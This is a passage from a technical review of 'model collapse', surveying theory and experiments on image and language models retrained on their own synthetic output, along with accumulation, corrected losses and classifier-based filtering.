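of its true value. At λ = 0.7, a half-real loop keeps 77% of the variance and a loop with one tenth real data keeps 27%. The size of the data set does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. Even at λ = 0.97, a loop with one tenth real data loses about a fifth of the variance for good. The simulations agree: with one tenth real data and λ only slightly below 1, larger data sets brought less and less improvement.

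A modest amount of synthetic data can still be worth having, but the tolerable amount does not grow in step with the real data. A rough calculation for the variance of a single feature shows why. When n_s synthetic samples join a much larger number n_r of real ones, they reduce the squared sampling error by about

2(2 − λ²) · n_s / n_r²

and add a squared bias of about

(1 − λ)² · n_s² / n_r²

(with the true variance set to 1). Both terms have n_r² underneath, so it cancels, and the two are equal at

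n_s ≈ 2(2 − λ²) / (1 − λ)².

The tolerable amount is about 34 synthetic samples at λ = 0.7 and 114 at λ = 0.85, whether there are ten thousand real samples or ten million. The numbers differ in 100 dimensions, but the tolerable amount still levels off as the real data grow. Synthetic data are therefore most useful to people with little real data. *A Theoretical Perspective* similarly finds that in a loop with a fixed real set, the best amount of synthetic data is larger when the real set is smaller.

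### A theorem on staying close to the first model

Fresh data may not be necessary. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, study a loop that keeps its n real images, adds r·n synthetic ones from the latest model each round, and continues training from that model's weights. They prove the loop is stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real images is large enough.

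More exactly, let θ* be the best parameters that the architecture could reach with unlimited real data, and let ε be the distance between the resulting model's output and the real distribution. Let α measure how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from θ*, and let L measure how much this curvature can vary from one picture to another. The theorem requires the first model to start close to θ* and

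r · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to θ* by at most about

r(α + εL) / (α − r(α + εL)),

which is less than 1, so the models converge to θ*. If the architecture can fit the data perfectly, ε is zero and the factor is r/(1 − r). With one synthetic picture for every four real ones it is a third. With one for every two it reaches 1 and the guarantee ends. The theorem thus covers only training sets that are less than one third synthetic, although Bertrand and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

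This version assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, every round adds some sampling error and some error from imperfect optimisation, but later rounds shrink the earlier errors, so the total stays in a neighbourhood of θ*. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, object that the theorem assumes bounds on these errors when deriving them is the hard part. They derive such bounds for models trained from scratch each round, but only for two simple kinds: diffusion models with a single hidden layer, and kernel density estimators, which place a small, smooth bump of probability on every training example. *A Theoretical Perspective* later gave a more general result. If a share a of every training set is real, the accumulated drift after i generations is at most proportional to

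(1 − (1 − a)ⁱ) / a,

which never exceeds 2 for a half-real mix or 10 for a mix with one tenth real data. As the real share approaches zero, the expression approaches i and grows without limit. The result also requires that changing a single real training example makes little difference to the output many generations later, which nobody has shown for a large image generator.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their loop on the same 70,000 faces, at 64 by 64 pixels, with EDM, a strong diffusion model. They retrained it 20 times, each time for the equivalent of 20 passes over the real photographs. Training on synthetic faces alone visibly ruined the pictures. When half the training images were real, the faces after 20 rounds looked about as good as those from a model retrained only on real photographs.

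The measurements are less favourable than the images' appearance suggests. On faces, FID stayed stable only when r was below 0.5, and it could drift upwards with the half-real mix (r = 1). On CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs are even smaller, EDM was stable at every ratio up to r = 1. EDM's recall rose over the rounds and its precision fell at every ratio, which would be unexpected if loss of variety were the main problem.

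The main objection to this work is that developers don't usually build a large new model by continuing from the previous model's weights. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure amounts to fine-tuning. The first model's weights hold much of what it learned from real data alone, and 20 further passes may not be enough to overwrite it. A model trained from scratch depends entirely on its training mix. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the theorem to groups of models and defends the assumption on the grounds that fine-tuning from an earlier state is common practice. That defence is fair for updates to an existing model, but it doesn't cover a new model with a different architecture, which can't inherit the old weights.

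This difference may not be the only reason for the disagreement with Alemohammad and colleagues, whose face experiments also used a GAN, larger pictures, and a share of real images that fell each round. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### Larger models, harder pictures and corrected estimators

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) tested whether the pattern holds for text-to-image models. They used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture for each of 1,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on these pictures and repeated the process for ten generations. The spread of the pictures' CLIP vectors shrank about four times as fast as when they fine-tuned on the real photographs.

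Meanwhile, the pictures matched their captions better and better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety, since objects and background details that the captions did not mention disappeared. A filter that ranks pictures by how well they fit the caption would presumably favor pictures without these details.

Colours also became more saturated with each generation. For ten occupations, the model drew more women after ten generations than before, even in occupations where most of the people it drew were already women. The fine-tuning captions contained no gendered words. Most of this shift disappeared when Hu and colleagues reduced the saturation after every round, so an error in colour can also change what the pictures show.

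FID reached 253 after ten generations of the loop, but repeatedly fine-tuning the model on pictures from the original model, with no loop, still gave an FID of 242. Most of the damage measured by FID therefore seems to come from prolonged fine-tuning on 1,000 synthetic pictures, and relatively little from feeding the output back. The loss of variety is better evidence for an effect of the loop, because it was clearly greater with the loop than in either comparison.

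Hu and colleagues also varied the guidance strength. After ten generations, results were better at intermediate settings that gave the original model a good FID than at the weakest or strongest setting. Turning off sampling bias therefore doesn't solve the problem in a real text-to-image model, because unguided images have their own flaws, which the next model learns.

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models from scratch in each generation, using only synthetic data. Digits stayed legible but turned into repetitive templates. With the same sampling budget and training settings, pictures from ImageNet-5, a small and more varied set of photographs, lost most recognisable objects within five generations and became textures and blobs of colour. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to how compressible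 the data are, since a few templates can represent all the digits but not the photographs.

The legible digits resemble those that Alemohammad and colleagues obtained with sampling bias, but differ from the illegible ones they obtained without it. Different sampling settings might explain the difference, but so might many other details of training.

Mayer, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the training procedure in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*. They start from the fact that maximum likelihood, the usual principle for fitting a model, often gives estimates that are wrong on average. For a sample of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and an unknown limit, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the limit is the largest number in the sample. This estimate is always too low, and on average it equals n/(n + 1) times the true limit. If each round draws 100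 new numbers using the previous round's estimate as the limit, the expected limit falls to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. Multiplying each estimate by (n + 1)/n removes the error on average.

No such formula exists for a deep generator, so Mayer and colleagues use a second network that takes a set of training data and outputs the generator's weights. During training, they apply a penalty whenever this network computes different weights from the generator's samples than from the real data. They tested the method with BigGAN on CIFAR-10 in a synthetic-only loop. The ordinary BigGAN collapsed after three generations, while the corrected version's FID rose only slightly.

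This is promising, but three generations of one small GAN are weak evidence. The correction is also unlikely to stop the decline completely, because the refitted Gaussian in the earlier calculations already uses an unbiased variance estimate and its variance still shrinks to zero. The method also has to draw samples throughout training, which Mayer and colleagues note takes a lot of computation for diffusion models, the most important design today.

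### Small data sets, few generations and the limits of FID

The later studies show the same pattern overall. Training loops that use only synthetic data fail in a few generations, and variety can disappear while individual pictures still look good. All of the experiments are small, and the evidence that real data prevent these problems comes mostly from faces, digits and CIFAR-10.

| Study | Generator | Data | Generations |
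|---|---|---|---|
| Alemohammad and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 70,000 faces, 128 × 128 pixels | up to 9 |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Diffusion model | 60,000 digits, 28 × 28 pixels | up to 20 |
| Bertrand and colleagues | EDM | 70,000 faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 20 |
| Mayer and colleagues | BigGAN | 50,000 photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 1,000 captions | 10 |
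| Vats and colleagues | Diffusion model | Digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 100 |

It's unclear which way this misleads. Small data sets exaggerate sampling error, which would matter much less with hundreds of millions of pictures. Cross-hatching, rising saturation and sampling bias don't shrink as the data grow, so they should carry over to larger models. Simple data such as digits probably make the loops look less harmful than they are, given what happened to ImageNet-5.

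The small number of generations matters less in practice, since a developer is unlikely to run a loop for hundreds of rounds, but it makes a slow decline hard to tell from a plateau. Comparing each model with its predecessor cannot replace a longer run, because successive models can become similar to each other while remaining far from the real data, as happened in several of the loops that Vats and colleagues ran.

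Relying on FID is a more basic weakness, because FID compares only the means and covariances of features and can miss a loss of variety entirely. Suppose a collection contains eight equally common kinds of picture, whose positions on two features are spaced evenly around a circle. A generator that draws only every second kind produces the same mean and covariance, so its FID is zero even though half of the kinds are missing.

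A test by Mayer and colleagues shows that choosing a model by overall FID can favor one that has learned rare cases less well. They trained a variational autoencoder on twenty times as many threes as sixes, without any loop, and compared it with their corrected version. The ordinary model had the better overall FID, 0.61 against 0.86, but its sixes were worse, with an FID of 9.9 against 6.0.

Recall measures variety better. In a loop that Alemohammad and colleagues ran on a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters, recall tracked the gradual loss of clusters more smoothly than total variance did. But recall can overstate variety. It counts a real picture as covered if it lies closer to some synthetic picture than that synthetic picture's fifth-nearest neighbour does. A badly drawn picture far from all the others has distant neighbours, so it can cover a large region of real pictures that the generator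 cannot draw. This may be why EDM's recall rose while its precision fell.

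## Experiments with language models, and the dispute over what counts as collapse

Variety is hard to measure in pictures because FID and recall depend on how another network describes them. Text is easier in one respect. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It therefore gives a definite probability to any text, whoever wrote it. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

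perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better on real text that the model was not trained on, but on generated text it only means that the text is predictable.

### Wikipedia articles rewritten nine times

The best-known language experiment comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who also proved the theorem on Gaussians. They used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 on the test articles. Fine-tuning on real articles brought this down to 34. The loop then ran as follows:

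1. Cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. For each block, let the current model write the next 64 tokens.
3. Fine-tune the next model on these continuations, which together are as long as the original articles.

Shumailov and colleagues ran this five times for nine generations. When later training sets contained no real articles, the models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points, which would put the worst of them at about 54 to 62, still much better than OPT-125M before fine-tuning. When a random tenth of the original articles stayed in every training set, the decline was minor, with plotted averages between about 32 and 42. The real articles may not explain the whole difference, because the models that kept them made ten passes over their training set and the others made five.

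Most of the generated text became more probable under the first model, but a small part became so improbable that the first model would almost never have written it. Given a prompt about who designed the towers of English parish churches, the first model wrote muddled sentences about revival architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages into which something had been translated, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

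To test whether the repetition in such lists was the whole problem, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases during generation. The penalty led the models to produce less probable continuations, their successors learned from those, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the models generated text with beam search, which follows the five most probable partial continuations and returns the most probable complete one. This biases the output so strongly that even a model that had learned Wikipedia perfectly would produce an unnaturally predictable training set, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline comes from retraining itself. Two other choices made the loop milder than it could have been. The prompts came from real articles, and performance on real validation articles determined which version of each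 model went on to the next round.

### Correct expressions that become alike

Natural text has no simple test of correctness. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, avoided this problem by training on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)". Their first training set held 10,000 different expressions that all evaluate to True, and a short program could check every expression a model produced. To measure variety, they counted the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one expression into another, divided that count by the length of the longer expression, and averaged the result over all pairs. In each generation, they trained a new model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch.

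| Next training set | Variety lost after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic expressions | All of it, by generation 39 |
| The previous set, with a tenth replaced by new synthetic expressions | 68% |
| Equal parts from the real set and every earlier generation | 30% |
| Everything so far, plus a new batch that is 90% synthetic and 10% fresh real data | 22% |

Under the last rule, the loss was about 36% when the new batches contained 0% or 1% real data, and about 11% at 25%. Briesch and colleagues expect variety to reach zero eventually under every rule, but the experiments ran for only fifty generations, too few to confirm this, and most of these results come from a single run.

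Correctness moved in the opposite direction after an initial drop. In the first generation about a fifth of the expressions were no longer True, but the share of True expressions then rose, reaching 100% by generation 6 in the fully synthetic loop. Another test by Briesch and colleagues makes it very unlikely that the models taught themselves logic. When all the original expressions were False, the loop ended with only False expressions. When half were True and half False, the average share of True expressions barely moved in ten generations, but of five runs, one quickly became all True, another quickly became all False, a third drifted towards True and two stayed balanced.

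The models were amplifying whatever was most common. They generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 and then rescales, so likely tokens become likelier. If this acted directly on the two kinds of expression, odds of 4 to 1 would become about 69 to 1 after five rounds, close to the observed result. Even odds would stay even until chance shifted them. The calculation is rough, because temperature acts on tokens rather than whole expressions, but it fits all three starting points. Measured quality can therefore rise over a training loop because the output has lost variety.

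A developer who checked only for duplicates would have noticed the loss of variety late, because the number of different expressions stayed stable until about generation 10, when variety had already fallen steeply. The number then dropped to around 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21.

### Why models become more certain of their own answers

Beam search and low temperatures both favour typical text. What happens without them? Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, start from a short argument. Suppose a model with parameters θ trains on samples y from exactly its own distribution p. The average push on its parameters is

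Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. So training on one's own output has no built-in tendency to make a model more certain. As with the refitted Gaussian, though, single runs can still drift.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. It answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. In the standard version, it made two passes over the answers and used top-p sampling, a common method that excludes the least likely tokens, with a threshold of 0.95. At this threshold, the model picks any token that has a probability of at least 95%. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the restriction tightens as the model becomes more certain.

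Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own answers, fell to 40% of its initial value within four rounds. Without the top-p cut-off it fell to about 54%, and with a single pass over the answers to about 79%. With both changes it stayed flat, but Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once. Most of the drop came from ordinary training choices that a developer can change at no cost.

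In the standard loop, overall accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but among the fifth of answers that the model was most confident about, it fell from 87% to 80%. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern more broadly: entropy, diversity and coverage of the tail shrink while loss, perplexity and accuracy look stable or even improve.

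### Keeping the old text

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the language-model loop with accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, the paper that also proved the bound for linear regression. They trained small models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose from one model to the next when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when the stories accumulated. They found the same difference with a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules and a variational autoencoder that generates pictures.

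GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two rules, but it means the loop started from unusually uniform text that had few rare patterns to lose.

Joshua Kazdan and colleagues studied the less compute-intensive rule that Dey and Donoho simulated, in which each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the loss on real test data appears to stabilise under this rule, but no theory explained why.

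For the mean of a Gaussian with known variance σ², a theory is easy to supply. Let Aₖ be the average of the pool after k batches of n samples. Model k trains on n of these kn samples, so its mean is Aₖ + sₖ, where the subsampling error sₖ has a variance of about (σ²/n)(1 − 1/k). The batch it writes adds a sampling error eₖ₊₁ of its own. The pool's average therefore moves to

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + (sₖ + eₖ₊₁)/(k + 1).

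Later errors contribute less and less, and their total stays finite. The newest model's expected squared error approaches π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93, times that of the first model. It is 2.65 times after 10 rounds and 2.90 times after 100, compared with 10 and 100 times under replacement. Training on a subsample is somewhat less accurate than training on the whole pool, but the error still levels off, even though only about one training sample in a hundred is real by round 100.

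### A loss function that ignores confident predictions

One group tried to curb the decline by changing how models learn from a contaminated training set. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, a paper that *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in 2026, observe that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to other unseen text. High confidence is thus a hint that a token is machine-made. Their truncated cross-entropy uses this as a filter on single tokens. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

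loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ.

With the paper's usual setting, γ = 0.9, the model learns nothing from tokens it already predicts with more than 90% confidence. The model acts as its own classifier, so the method needs no labels or second model.

The reasoning is clearest for a Gaussian. Suppose sampling bias multiplies the variance by λ every round. If one throws away all samples within a standard deviations of the mean, the variance of the rest is larger by a factor of

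η(a) = 1 + a · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution. The variance holds steady if λ · η(a) = 1. For λ = 0.9 this requires a ≈ 0.13, which means discarding the most typical 10% of samples. Discarding more makes the variance grow without limit, so one has to know how strong the bias is. The correction also restores only the amount of spread. A generator that has forgotten herons does not get them back, and the extra weight goes to whatever unusual samples are left, including mistakes.

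Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues ran their main experiments on versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. At every stage, the latest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added a new block of human text. By the sixth stage, about a sixth of the text was human. They present this as accumulation, but each block of human text is rewritten at every stage after it is added, so the setup is closer to a fresh-data loop in which the share of human text keeps falling.

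The paper reports that its method lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, though its conclusion puts the gain at 1.7 times. The 2.3 figure comes from a test on facts in the first block of text, which counts the rounds of rewriting until the score falls below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect result. With ordinary training, the score fell below that threshold between the first and second rounds. With the new loss function, it did so after three. A ratio of two such small counts is very sensitive to the choice of threshold, so I would not read much into either figure.

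The benchmark scores are a better check. On Wikipedia text, Llama averaged 65.9% with the ordinary loss and 67.8% with the new one before training on any synthetic data. After five rounds of rewriting, the averages were 59.4% and 61.1%. Both fell by about 6.5 points, so the new loss improved the model from the start but did not slow its decline. Gemma shows the same pattern. The gap between the two versions widened only for Llama on a second, mixed data set, from about 2.0 to 2.6 points. The better evidence for the method is that it kept word frequencies in the generated text closer to those of the original articles than the ordinary loss did.

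Sumit and colleagues tested the truncated loss in their own loop, starting with a model calibrated so that its average confidence matched its accuracy. After five rounds of standard training, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. With the truncated loss, confidence was 1.9 points below accuracy, and accuracy was unchanged. The method therefore countered overconfidence, at least in that model, but it did not make the model significantly better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Replacing half of the generated answers with human reference answers left confidence 19 points below accuracy.

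Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also report gains for variational autoencoders, but they leave open whether any of this carries over to diffusion models and GANs, the main image generators.

### Eight definitions in three families

Researchers have used "collapse" to mean several things, including rising perplexity, bizarre text, and expressions that are all the same. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions. Many papers never state which definition they use, and some switch between several. The definitions fall into three families.

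| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all compared with training on real data; growth without limit |
| Shape of the distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero; whole kinds of data vanish or blend together; the tail vanishes; outputs appear that real data would never contain |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes, so that extra data reduce the error less than real data would |

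The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not under another. For linear regression, Schaeffer and colleagues find that accumulating data leads to collapse under two of the eight definitions, while replacing data does so under four.

The dispute was more heated over the StyleGAN2 models that Alemohammad and colleagues trained to generate faces. When the training loop kept all earlier data, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the models had become worse than one trained on real photographs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Nobody disputed the measurements, but the first team was asking whether synthetic data did any harm, and the second whether the harm had a limit.

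Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpret the OPT-125M experiment. In the preprint's version of the curves, perplexity first rises, then falls and settles 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that the error did not grow without limit and that neither the tails of the distribution nor whole kinds of text disappeared. They see collapse in the experiment only in the sense that later models wrote things the first model never would have.

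They are right about the error, but average perplexity can't show that the tail survived. If one token in a hundred belongs to rare material, and a later model gives these tokens only a seventh of their former probability, perplexity rises from 34 to just 34.7. The growing share of highly predictable text in the same experiment is a better clue and suggests that some of the tail was lost, though beam search may be the cause.

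### Is replacement realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the experiments that deserve attention are those that realistically reflect how large models are trained on web text. They list five trends such experiments should include: computing power grows, training sets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data are added to real data instead of replacing them, and the share of real data falls. The training sets for Meta's Llama models, for instance, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Existing web text isn't deleted after a model is trained, and the leading companies already hold large collections of human text from before generated material became widespread.

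Schaeffer and colleagues give little weight to most of the alarming results because they come from training loops in which new synthetic data replaces earlier data. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose some tails and modes of the data distribution, and they think scaling laws may change too. They consider the popular prediction that future models will be useless wrong, and think the loss of diversity deserves the attention instead.

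This argument is convincing for web-scale training, but less so for smaller projects that deliberately build a training set from a generator's output. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, as in the Qwen3 experiment, is a case of replacement, and people do it to avoid paying for labels.

The strongest opposing case starts from the falling share of real data, which Schaeffer and colleagues themselves call a realistic condition. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts lasting harm under that condition. A bound relative to the first model also gives little reassurance to a developer who expects far more data to produce a much better model.

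The opposing case becomes stronger still once sampling bias enters, because the π²/6 bound covers only random errors. Suppose that data accumulate in equal batches, but each model draws its samples with only a fraction λ of the pool's variance. Batch k then multiplies the variance of the pool by

1 − (1 − λ)/k.

The product of these factors goes to zero, so variety still disappears in the end, although every sample remains in the pool. In this simple model at least, accumulation bounds the error but only slows the loss of variety. At λ = 0.7, the pool keeps 55% of its variance after ten batches and 28% after a hundred, while replacement leaves only 4% after ten. With a mild bias of λ = 0.97, accumulation keeps 94% after ten batches. Schaeffer and colleagues remark that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the rules for accumulating data to any definition of collapse other than average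 error.

As critics of synthetic data argue, a growing synthetic share does lasting harm if the samples are biased and no fresh real data arrive. But the harm depends heavily on how the samples are drawn, and it can be too slow to matter over the few generations anyone is likely to run. For example, the logical expressions lost about a third of their variety in 50 generations at a temperature of 0.8, with all data kept and no fresh data added.

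### Where a 2026 review comes down

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse in the pessimists' terms, as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible, and write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Yet their advice is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues consider normal practice. Xie and Hu recommend that developers keep a core of human data in every round, add synthetic data to it instead of replacing it, limit the synthetic share, and avoid settings that cut off unlikely outputs. They also recommend that developers record how they made each synthetic sample, so that they can go back when variety starts to fall.

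Xie and Hu recommend that synthetic data make up 60% to 90% of training data for low-risk creative work such as pictures, 30% to 50% for language models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They cite no experiment that compares these levels, and the calculations and experiments so far suggest that no single percentage could be right, because the tolerable share depends on the sampling bias, the amount of real data and the number of generations. Their advice to keep real data has much better support. The review is careless in places. For example, it credits *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* with the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified.

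## Mathematical results on filtering with a classifier

A classifier can supply information that the generator lacks, and in one ideal case a filter built on it corrects the generator's errors completely.

### Accepting samples in proportion to a density ratio

Suppose that a discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and generated pictures until no further improvement is possible. Write p_r(x) for the density of real pictures at x and p_g(x) for the density of generated ones. The discriminator's output is then

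D(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x)).

If pictures like x are three times as common among the real ones as among the generated ones, D(x) is 3/4. Solving for the ratio of the two densities gives

w(x) = p_r(x) / p_g(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) uses this ratio in rejection sampling, an old statistical method. Each generated picture x is accepted with probability w(x)/M, where M is the largest value of w. The accepted pictures have a density proportional to p_g(x) · w(x), which equals p_r(x), so they follow the real distribution exactly, although the generator has not changed.

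For example, suppose that half of the real pictures show ducks and half show herons, but the generator draws 80% ducks and 20% herons.

| | Real share | Generated share | D | Ratio w | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks | 50% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Herons | 50% | 20% | 0.71 | 2.5 | 100% |

Out of 100 generated pictures, 20 ducks and 20 herons remain, so the mix is 50/50 and the yield is 40%. The yield of this filter is always 1/M.

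The filter must choose at random which three quarters of the ducks to reject, because there may be nothing wrong with any of them. A filter that kept every picture with D above 0.5 would keep all the herons and no ducks. Azadi and colleagues decided against a threshold because a kind of picture that the generator produces too often should still appear sometimes.

If the generator never draws herons, no classifier can help, because the filter has none to accept. If one picture in a thousand shows a heron, the filter still works in principle, but M is 500, so it takes 500 candidates on average to get each accepted picture. Small errors in many features also make M large. With 100 independent features, each with a largest ratio of only 1.1, M is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

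Azadi and colleagues ran into this problem. For 98.9% of the generated pictures they examined, the exact rule gave an acceptance probability below one in ten thousand. They raised all the acceptance probabilities until the yield was usable, so the output no longer matches the real distribution exactly. On ImageNet, the adjusted filter lowered a GAN's FID from 14.8 to just under 14. On a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, it raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. They did not train another generator on the accepted samples.

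Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, work out the best rule for a developer who can afford only K candidates per accepted sample. It is

a(x) = min(c · w(x)/M, 1),

with c chosen so that the average acceptance rate is 1/K. With K = 2 in the bird example, the filter accepts every heron and 37.5% of the ducks, and the mix improves from 80/20 to 60/40. They prove that no other rule with the same budget comes closer to the real distribution, for a broad family of distance measures. At any given level of recall, the filter multiplies the best achievable precision by K, up to the maximum of 1.

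*Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* notes that these filtering methods need an optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee in practice. Errors in the ratio carry over directly to the output. If the discriminator in the bird example gives scores too close to 0.5, returning 0.45 for ducks and 0.65 for herons, the filter accepts 44% of the ducks and leaves a 64/36 mix, which corrects only about half of the imbalance.

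### Filters that keep whatever scores high

Most filters do not estimate a density ratio and simply favour pictures with high scores. Suppose that a generator draws ducks and herons equally often, which is correct, but the filter accepts 90% of the ducks and 60% of the herons, perhaps because herons have thin legs that generators often draw badly. If the next generator learns the accepted mix perfectly, one round turns 50/50 into 60/40. In general, a round multiplies the density by the acceptance rate and rescales:

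pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · a(x).

Each round multiplies the odds of a duck by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After five rounds the odds are 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so about 88% of the mix is ducks. After ten rounds it is 98%. The speed of the shift depends only on the ratio of the acceptance rates, so a filter that accepts 90% and 60% shifts the mix as fast as one that accepts 9% and 6%.

Even a density-ratio filter has this problem if a developer trains the discriminator once and reuses it. In the original example, the first round corrects 80/20 to 50/50. A second round with the same acceptance rates, 25% for ducks and 100% for herons, overshoots to 20/80, and later rounds shift the mix further toward herons. An ideal discriminator retrained on the new generator's output would give a ratio of 1 everywhere, so the filter would accept everything and leave the mix at 50/50.

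Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove where this ends. Their model comes from services such as Midjourney, which offer several pictures for each prompt and let the user pick one. The generator draws K candidates, and the user or classifier picks candidate k with probability

e^r(xₖ) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)),

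where r is a reward, such as a classifier's score. The next generator trains on the picked samples. When K is large, the density is multiplied by e^r(x) each round, so that after t rounds

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)).

A reward gap of 0.4 between ducks and herons gives a factor of almost 1.5, about the same as before. The formula also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune a model to people's ratings while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. Ten rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as tuning a model once in this way with a tenth of the penalty.

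For any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward that the first generator can reach. The rise stops only when the variance is zero, that is, when all outputs have the same reward. If the first generator reaches r* with positive probability, the loop converges to that generator's own output restricted to the samples with reward r*.

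Variety among samples with equal scores therefore survives. If a classifier gave every acceptable picture the same score, the loop would remove the unacceptable ones and leave the rest in their original proportions. Most classifiers return a continuous score, so pictures scoring 0.98 slowly displace those scoring 0.97. Keeping only the top tenth in every round reduces variety much faster. If a generator learned each selection perfectly, after five rounds it would produce only what had been the top 0.001% of the first generator's output.

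The proof assumes unlimited samples and a generator that can represent any distribution. A real generator would reproduce each selection less exactly, which could slow the narrowing, but sampling error would add random losses.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a generator for CIFAR-10 and a classifier that was right on 92% of test photographs. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's probability for "airplane", airplanes dominated within ten rounds, as expected. The more worrying run used the classifier's highest class probability as the reward. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became steadily more unequal.

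Real data limit the drift. In the example with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.6, suppose that half of each training set consists of real pictures with a 50/50 mix. The share of ducks, p, then settles where

p = 0.25 + 0.5 · 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p),

which gives 59%. With only a tenth of real pictures it settles at 87%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound on the distance from the real distribution, but only if the picked samples make up less than 1/K of the training set. For a choice among four pictures, that means less than a quarter. In their CIFAR-10 test with one third picked samples, the class shares stayed roughly even while the average reward still rose.

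This protection assumes that whoever picks the samples means well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not protect the loop from people who pick samples to mislead the model. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's preferences change along with the pictures the model produces, so the loop can settle on a different result. The paper identifies drifting preferences as a further risk.

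### Less variance, more bias

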